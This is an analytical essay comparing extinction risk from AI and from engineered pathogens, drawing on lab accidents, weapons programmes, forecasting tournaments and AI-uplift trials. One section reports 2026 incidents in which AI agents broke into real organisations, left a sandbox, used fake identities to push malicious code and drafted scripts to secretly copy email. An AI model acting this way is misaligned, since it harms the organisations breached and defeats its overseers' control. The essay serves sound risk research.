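| Natural extinction risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 82% |

If the risk of extinction were 1% per century, humanity would almost certainly not have survived this long. A risk of 0.1% is compatible with survival, though survival would have been unlikely, and below that level the evidence barely favors one figure over another. The result is therefore an upper limit, and the true risk could be much lower. The limit is 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 1 in 870 per century, if it is set at the risk that would have given humanity a one in ten chance of surviving, and 1 in 14,000 per year if that chance is one in a million. If the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, shares the same risk, the one in ten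 limit drops to 1 in 870,000 per year.

A long record of survival might reflect luck, since only a species that has survived can look back at its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that a species that survived by luck would usually have a shorter history. If natural disasters typically killed off species like ours within a thousand years, the few that lived long enough to do science would mostly be those that got there exceptionally fast, after about a thousand years. In the simplest version of their model, this survivorship bias changes the ceiling by less than a factor of two.

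The answer fails if science had to take nearly 200,000 years to appear, because every species that developed science would then have a long history, however dangerous its world. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The fossil record is also consistent with their result. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals fall below the researchers' upper limit.

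The inference works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over those 200,000 years. Nobody could engineer a pathogen until the 1970s, so the relevant period of survival for engineered pathogens is about 50 years. With t = 50 in the formula, the one in ten test rules out only annual risks above roughly 4.5%. A risk of zero would pass, and so would a risk of 4% a year, which would make extinction about 98% likely within a century. Fifty years of survival therefore can't distinguish Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics from a far smaller or larger one.

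Natural disease is an intermediate case, because aircraft now carry it around the world. But for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions would have to have made that outcome 14 to 870 times more likely. The argument that biosecurity matters for preventing human extinction therefore depends almost entirely on pathogens that people make, alter or release.

### Three laboratory accidents

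In 1977 an influenza virus genetically almost identical to strains from around 1950 broke out in the Soviet Union and China. Influenza mutates constantly, so the virus would have changed far more if it had been circulating since then. Someone had probably kept it frozen, and it then either escaped from a laboratory or infected people during a vaccine trial. It spread worldwide, mainly among people under about 26, who were too young to have gained immunity from related strains. A common estimate is 700,000 deaths, or less than 0.02% of the world's population at the time, though the data behind it are thin.

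A year later, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at Birmingham's medical school in England. The disease had already stopped spreading naturally. Her mother caught it and survived, and health workers traced, isolated and vaccinated contacts before it could spread further. Investigators never proved how the virus reached her.

In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. That year, Matthew Meselson and other American scientists began investigating in the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

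The three accidents had very different outcomes mainly because they involved different organisms. Anthrax does not spread readily from person to person, so the deaths stopped once the cloud had gone. Smallpox does, but Britain had a vaccine and only a small number of contacts to trace. The influenza virus spread unchecked because it was contagious, hard to trace and new to young people.

Such accidents show that dangerous organisms can escape from well-funded institutions, and that governments may hide this for years. They are poor evidence of how bad an escape could be, because that depends on which organisms laboratories hold. Even a hundred escapes of ordinary influenza would reveal little about how much harm a more dangerous organism could do.

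### Weapons programmes and attackers

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest bioweapons programme in history. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, and Western governments grasped its extent only after senior scientists defected, the first of them in 1989. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using these weapons in war.

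Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected an apocalypse, had less skill and far more desire to kill. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo. These attempts caused no known deaths. The anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The sect then turned to sarin, a nerve agent and chemical weapon, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

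The anthrax letters of 2001, sent by somebody with access to far better material, killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, but he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The sender does not seem to have been trying to kill as many people as possible, since anthrax barely spreads between people and some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin.

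No actor in these cases had both the skill to make a contagious weapon and the will to release it. The Soviet programme had much of the skill but belonged to a government that would have suffered from a pandemic too. Aum wanted mass death but couldn't produce a working biological weapon. This pattern is somewhat reassuring, but it rests on very few cases and would be less reassuring if the skill became easier to acquire. Aum also succeeded in making and using a nerve agent, so its failure with biology doesn't prove that such groups are incompetent, as people often assume.

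### AI agents in 2026

In the best-known AI incident, from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' usual safeguards because it believed they were isolated from the internet. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* adds that the agents collaborated, compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and reached several other outside systems. OpenAI described all this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

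Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which its models breached real organisations. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists these and many later disclosures. The table gives the outcomes of the main incidents outside Hugging Face.

| When | Who ran the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
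| May | Google, through a contractor | Broke into three companies |
| 18 June | OpenAI | Infiltrated an Australian health statistics portal; no personal data accessed |
| Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Breached three organisations |
| 18 July | Anthropic | Sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police, which ended up marked as spam |
| Disclosed 5 August | Meta, through a contractor | Broke into one company |
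| Summer | UK AI Security Institute, testing an Anthropic model | Used fake identities to press a developer to accept malicious code |
| 20 October | Trajectory Labs, a research company | About 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI |
| 25–30 October | A security researcher | Took customer records from WorkOS, a software company |

The last two incidents came to light in November. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), Trajectory Labs had given its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The company identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports WorkOS's statement that a researcher had come forward and said the agent had left its test environment by accident. Bot Mutiny also notes that other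 people had deliberately used agents built with the same software against South Korean banks, so the record also includes ordinary misuse.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8%, but with so few runs the underlying rate for the same tests could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14%. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs come to about 1 in 47,000. The two rates differ nearly 4,000-fold because they measure different things. Breaking into an organisation is much rarer than unauthorised action of any kind, and most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no route to the internet. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in everyday use.

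### Whether these were losses of control

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that loss-of-control events are already happening, and that OpenAI temporarily lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. In this comparison, though, loss of control also means that people can no longer correct the systems. OpenAI regained control, so the Hugging Face incident meets only half of the definition.

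The incidents also differ in how much they reveal about the agents. In some, developers had told the agents that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left an internet connection open. An agent that attacks a real company, believing the company is fictional, has made a mistake its developers led it into. An employee of a security firm argues in TechRadar that weak infrastructure deserves much of the blame, which seems right for these cases. The argument is less convincing for the Anthropic model that pressed a developer to accept malicious code. Anthropic says it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after staff told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

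Slow detection is the more worrying pattern. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. WorkOS found the theft of its records five days after the first unauthorised access. Google confirmed its May break-ins in September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The argument that people could lose control of AI relies on the assumption that they will be slow to notice problems. In these cases they were slow even under test conditions, when they had every reason to be watching. OpenAI's disclosure of 18 November provides a counterexample, an agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly but never ran them.

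### How far each record can be extended

Pandemic modellers can extrapolate from small outbreaks to large ones because person-to-person infection drives both. Their estimates are solid up to the scale of COVID-19 and reasonable up to that of the 1918 flu. For larger pandemics, the estimates depend increasingly on assumptions about how societies behave when tens of millions are dying.

No comparable theory links a break-in at a software company to a permanent loss of control. None of the incidents in the table killed anyone, according to the published accounts, and the direct harm was small. This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because a year or two of AI incidents is a very short record. Madhav and colleagues show that when rare, huge events cause most of the damage, a short record usually misses them and makes the average look too low. For Ebola and related viruses, for example, the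 estimated average size of an outbreak rose as more outbreaks occurred. If capable agents have been in wide use for two years, the survival test applied earlier to engineered pathogens would rule out only annual extinction risks above about two-thirds.

A count of disclosures can't establish a trend either. Companies began searching their old test logs after July, so part of the rise in reported incidents comes from the search. AI developers also replace their systems every few months, whereas influenza viruses change within limits that biologists understand fairly well. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those Mythos 5 took. If so, the 2026 figures overstate how often the next models will attempt break-ins. But newer models may also succeed more often when they try.

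## What forecasters and experts estimate

Estimates of the probability of human extinction or an AI takeover rest on judgement. The ratio of one risk to the other matters more for choosing between the causes than the size of either. A pessimist may put both risks ten times as high as an optimist does and still agree with the optimist about the ratio. The ratio should come from a single source where possible, since estimates from different sources cover different events and periods.

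### Estimates that cover both causes

The largest set of estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran in 2022. Its participants were experts and superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). Hadshar gives the tournament's figures for AI, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives those for biology. The table compares the tournament's medians with Toby Ord's estimates, an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and the personal views of Andrew Snyder-Beattie and his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Where a source estimates engineered and natural pathogens separately, the biology column adds the two estimates.

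| Source | Date | Event and horizon | AI | Biology | AI ÷ biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3.85% | 3.1 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Same | 2.13% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| XPT experts | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 3 |
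| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Same | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 |
| Snyder-Beattie | 2025 | A threat to human survival, apparently within a lifetime | 30%, for the sake of argument | 1–3% | 10–30 |
| Cotra | About 2025 | Existential risk, no horizon given | 20–30% | 1–3% | 7–30 |

Every ratio favours AI, but the lowest and the highest both come from the superforecasters. This is because they seem to expect about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, but only about one in 80 engineered-pathogen catastrophes, as dividing their extinction medians by their catastrophe medians suggests. For the experts, the same calculation gives one in four for AI and one in three for engineered pathogens. The two groups therefore disagree moderately about whether an engineered pandemic will kill hundreds of millions of people, but far more about whether anyone would survive one that did.

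The experts' ratio of three is less reliable than it looks, because the estimates came from two different groups: about 30 AI experts for AI and seven biosecurity experts for biology. Ord's ratio is also three, but it is one person's judgement.

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a biological catastrophe is more likely to kill him than a car accident. He gave no estimate of his own for AI. He argued that even if AI carries a 30% risk of extinction, biology is at most about ten times less important, so its neglectedness and tractability could make up the difference. The tenfold figure holds at the top of his range for biological risk, but at 1% the gap is thirtyfold. Cotra mostly defers to him on biology, so the matching numbers in the last two rows of the table are not independent estimates.

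Snyder-Beattie used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria, which is part of his estimate, at 1 to 2%. He thinks it may now be about 0.25% because nearly all the relevant scientists have come to oppose making them.

Estimates of AI risk vary even more when sources that cover only one of the causes are included. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gives a 65% chance that capable planning systems will be feasible by 2070. It multiplies this by 80% for strong incentives to build them, 40% for safe versions being much harder to build, and 65% for some of them seeking power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%, which the remaining steps reduce to a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Fodor, a critic of Ord, puts the risk by 2120 at 0.0005%, 10,000 times lower than Carlsmith's figure. The estimates of biological risk that Williams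 collects range from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%, a factor of about 330.

### How the tournament tried to produce agreement

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in a four-stage forecasting tournament. They first made individual forecasts and explained their reasons, and later debated in teams. Each team wrote a shared page with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower numbers, and the main points of dispute. Prizes rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to bring the two groups to agree on good predictions.

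Rewarding accuracy itself was harder. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback arrives so slowly. Also, nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction by 2100. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest.

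The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Both figures are far below the group medians. If people who can predict their peers can also predict the world, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters gained their advantage by predicting one another, and they are a small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

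The organisers kept the questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the debate because they feared participants would write down dangerous ideas. Participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. Only the AI figures therefore reflect months of debate.

Teams debated a milder biological question, whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The experts' median probability for an engineered pathogen was 10.25%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts these forecasts into annual risks and finds that the experts expected the risk from engineered pandemics to nearly double after 2030 and fall after 2050. Such a peak would be a reason to prioritise defences that can be ready soon.

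### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other group's forecasts much. At the end, the median forecast for human extinction from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence, but less puzzling if people look for support for their existing beliefs when no result is likely to embarrass them. Consistent with that explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

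The lack of agreement may partly reflect a tiring exercise, and some participants blame the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another wanted to call people and ask about their assumptions, which was difficult to do in a comment thread. A third commenter says that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

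A more focused attempt to reduce the disagreement did little better. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to search for near-term events that would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

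The tournament's participants agreed more about where extra resources should go. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, and the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one.

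### How the early questions turned out

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

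Experts and forecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also cover weapons and climate technology. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. Median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual ones, but they did not clearly beat the trend rule.

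The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. So far it can't, because accuracy on the 38 questions is nearly uncorrelated with beliefs about each long-term risk.

The errors in forecasting AI progress still matter for the comparison, because the extinction forecasts depended on how fast AI advances. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If AI is advancing faster than the superforecasters expected, their own reasoning implies a higher AI estimate. At 1% for AI and an unchanged 0.012% for biology, extinction from AI would be more than 80 times as likely. But the biology estimate might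 also rise, since advanced AI could help people make pathogens.

### Forecasts of AI-aided epidemics

The most detailed forecasts of that danger concern a much smaller event than those in the table. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

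The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an LLM matched the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. If those annual risks stayed constant for 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 7% at the lower rate and 31% at the higher one.

Most participants did not expect an LLM to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

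The study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. One set would require advanced models to stay proprietary and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the other would make DNA synthesis screening a legal requirement. By these estimates, the measures would together remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The estimates assume that everyone adopts the measures and that they work as intended, but nobody has tested them together in the real world.

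A later survey suggests that the jump to 1.5% was too large. In August 2025, after o3 had met the threshold, researchers running a laboratory trial approached the institute about another set of forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. They defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, also counting any that did $1 trillion of damage. If the earlier conditional forecasts had held, this panel should have started near 1.5%, but its median for 2028 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once participants learned that AI had given novices in the trial no significant help. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to worry more when asked to imagine an AI scoring high on a written test than after one has done so.

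Experts and superforecasters disagree less about the chance of an epidemic killing 100,000 people in 2028 than about extinction. The institute's chief executive makes this point in a comment under *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*. A likely reason is that such an epidemic would resemble past events, so both groups have similar evidence.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the forecast into six quantities, which it combines to estimate annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work reached similar medians, though all the forecasts had high uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they had the author's report when they made their forecasts.

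### Accuracy over decades

Nobody has shown that anyone can forecast unprecedented events several decades ahead. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years.

The best available evidence over longer periods comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The questions did not fully resolve until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, which shows that some foresight over 25 years is possible. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and have known causes, and engineered pandemics and advanced AI don't resemble them much.

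Forecasts can also fail simple checks before they resolve. Tournament teams usually estimated from history that a natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity about once in 300 years, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the experts' was 8.14%. Most forecasters justified their lower estimates by pointing to modern medicine. But simulations by Madhav and colleagues, which already allow for vaccines, imply a chance of about 37% over the same period for a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people. On the superforecasters' figures, an AI catastrophe is only 1.2 times as likely as a biological one, so even a modest increase in their estimate for natural pandemics could make a biological catastrophe the more likely of the two.

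The experts' biological forecasts are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050, both for states and for other groups. Yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular ways this could happen, or may have had in mind one that the questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The different end dates might also explain some of the gap.

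How a survey asks for a probability can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in X", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, since experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a commenter pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand. Comparing the two risks as a ratio offers some protection, because the ratio doesn't change if the wording lowers both estimates by the same factor. Participants who gave high numbers for one risk did tend to give high numbers for the others.

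### Who the experts were and what medians hide

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Eight of the 14 biosecurity experts who started were graduate students. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pathogens*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the survey should carry little weight because the sample was tiny and the experts were already concerned about such risks. Williams agrees that these experts do not represent their field.

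One reply is that people may join a field because good arguments persuaded them, so their concern need not be a bias, but we can't tell from the forecasts whether this is so. A stronger reply is that any such bias probably raises both estimates. Every group in the tournament, including experts in unrelated fields, thought biology less likely than AI to cause extinction, so the ranking doesn't depend on the seven biosecurity experts, though the ratio of three does.

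A median can hide wide disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, but a quarter put it at 0.005% or below and a quarter at 1% or above, a 200-fold gap. Error bars on the median don't show this disagreement, because they indicate how precisely the median was estimated.

The choice of average can change the answer. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their median is 0.1% and their mean is 2.2%. A donor who trusts all five equally should use the mean to calculate expected deaths, but the mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The institute reports medians, which are less sensitive to outliers but may understate the risk that such a donor should act on.

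### Events that fall under both causes

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic. But their definition included losses of $100 billion, which a single cyberattack might cause. Their estimates can't be compared directly with the tournament's, which are for events that kill about 800 million people.

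A pandemic made with AI is harder to assign to one cause. The tournament asked separately about extinction from AI and from engineered pathogens, so a participant could have counted the same event twice. Suppose the experts' 3% for AI and their 1% for engineered pathogens both include the same half a percentage point for an AI-made pandemic. The ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk is then 3 to 0.5, or 6 to 1, if the pandemic is counted only under AI, and 2.5 to 1 if it is counted only under engineered pathogens.

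*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an unrecoverable AI-related catastrophe at 11.7%. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 percentage points, and the other 6.0 come from further routes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse. Counting only loss of control as an AI risk would roughly halve the estimate.

A reader asked Cotra the same question. She guesses that Snyder-Beattie's estimate of 1 to 3% includes people who use AI to make pathogens, but not misaligned AI systems that use pathogens to seize power. Because pandemic defences would also partly protect against such systems, she thinks her comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's lead.

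## Experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

How far the two causes overlap depends largely on how much AI helps would-be attackers. A donor can treat pandemics and AI as almost separate problems if it helps them only a little, but if it helps them a lot, progress in AI also raises the biological risk. Researchers have measured this help, called "uplift", by giving AI to some people and only the internet to others. The people with AI did far better on most computer-based tests, but only slightly better, if at all, in laboratory work.

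### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

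Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three form the core of that process: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The organisers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

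The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the experiment.

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The figures for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

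| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest to significance, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, even though they didn't help more people finish.

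The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. AI companies might prefer a low estimate of uplift, while a biosecurity funder might benefit from a high one. Both organizations had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main outcome before participants began, so they couldn't switch to a more convenient one later.

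### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes in total, chance could easily have changed which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

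The organisers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and a panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. Its failure to find significant uplift is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

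It is much better evidence against the large effects people had predicted. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for similar novices using those models is unlikely to be above about 13%, half the panel's forecast.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times (interval 0.69 to 2.35). At the top of that range, a success rate of 6.6% would rise to about 15%.

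These estimates use more of the data, but the researchers made them after seeing how few people succeeded. Much of the information also comes from tasks that many participants passed, so the result for the core sequence depends partly on assuming that AI helps with hard tasks in roughly the same way as with easier ones. DNA assembly may be an exception.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials in secret, and did some tasks in simplified form. But participants also had at most 156 hours, worked without helpers and weren't allowed to study at home. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. No public experiment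 tests every step, and an ethical one hardly could. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that even if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only be twice as high.

The trial also tested only novices, excluding anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. A trained biologist needs less help but is better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions, so AI could help them either less or more than it helps a novice. The result is a reason to worry less about an amateur with a mid-2025 chatbot, but it provides little evidence about a sect or a state that employs scientists.

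### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people read the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and struggle to write down. Others thought the models weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the answer in participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their joint RAND and SecureBio analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, focuses on the DNA assembly task.

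The first part of that task, choosing the right materials and a suitable method, needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what people used in their last attempt. They found that 33 had used the right materials and 29 of those had also used a workable method, while 12 people succeeded at the task.

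The success rate for the hands-on part is therefore 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). Many participants failed before their manual skill mattered, partly because of the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful, so the others might have done worse in the lab even with good advice. Practical skill also still mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed after choosing the right materials and method. The internet group did about as well on the whole task without AI advice, which suggests that the models' wrong answers cancelled out any help they gave.

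The analysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on checking the models' answers, not on testing new participants in the lab.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people overestimate how much protection inexperience provides. It says the term "tacit knowledge" covers both routine skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, and the ability to diagnose undocumented failures, which takes years to learn. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, well above what the organisers expected. But on each of the harder tasks, fewer than a fifth of either group succeeded, even with all the equipment provided.

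### Tests at a computer

The best-known test of AI's practical knowledge in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a problem with an experiment and lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries on a question with four statements, and about once in a thousand on a question with ten.

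About three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test and averaged 22%. Anthropic notes that the questions were in their own specialities. The latest models score 55 to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Code World Model roughly matches the human baseline, even though it performs at or below the level of other open-source models on this test and a similar one about dangerous human pathogens.

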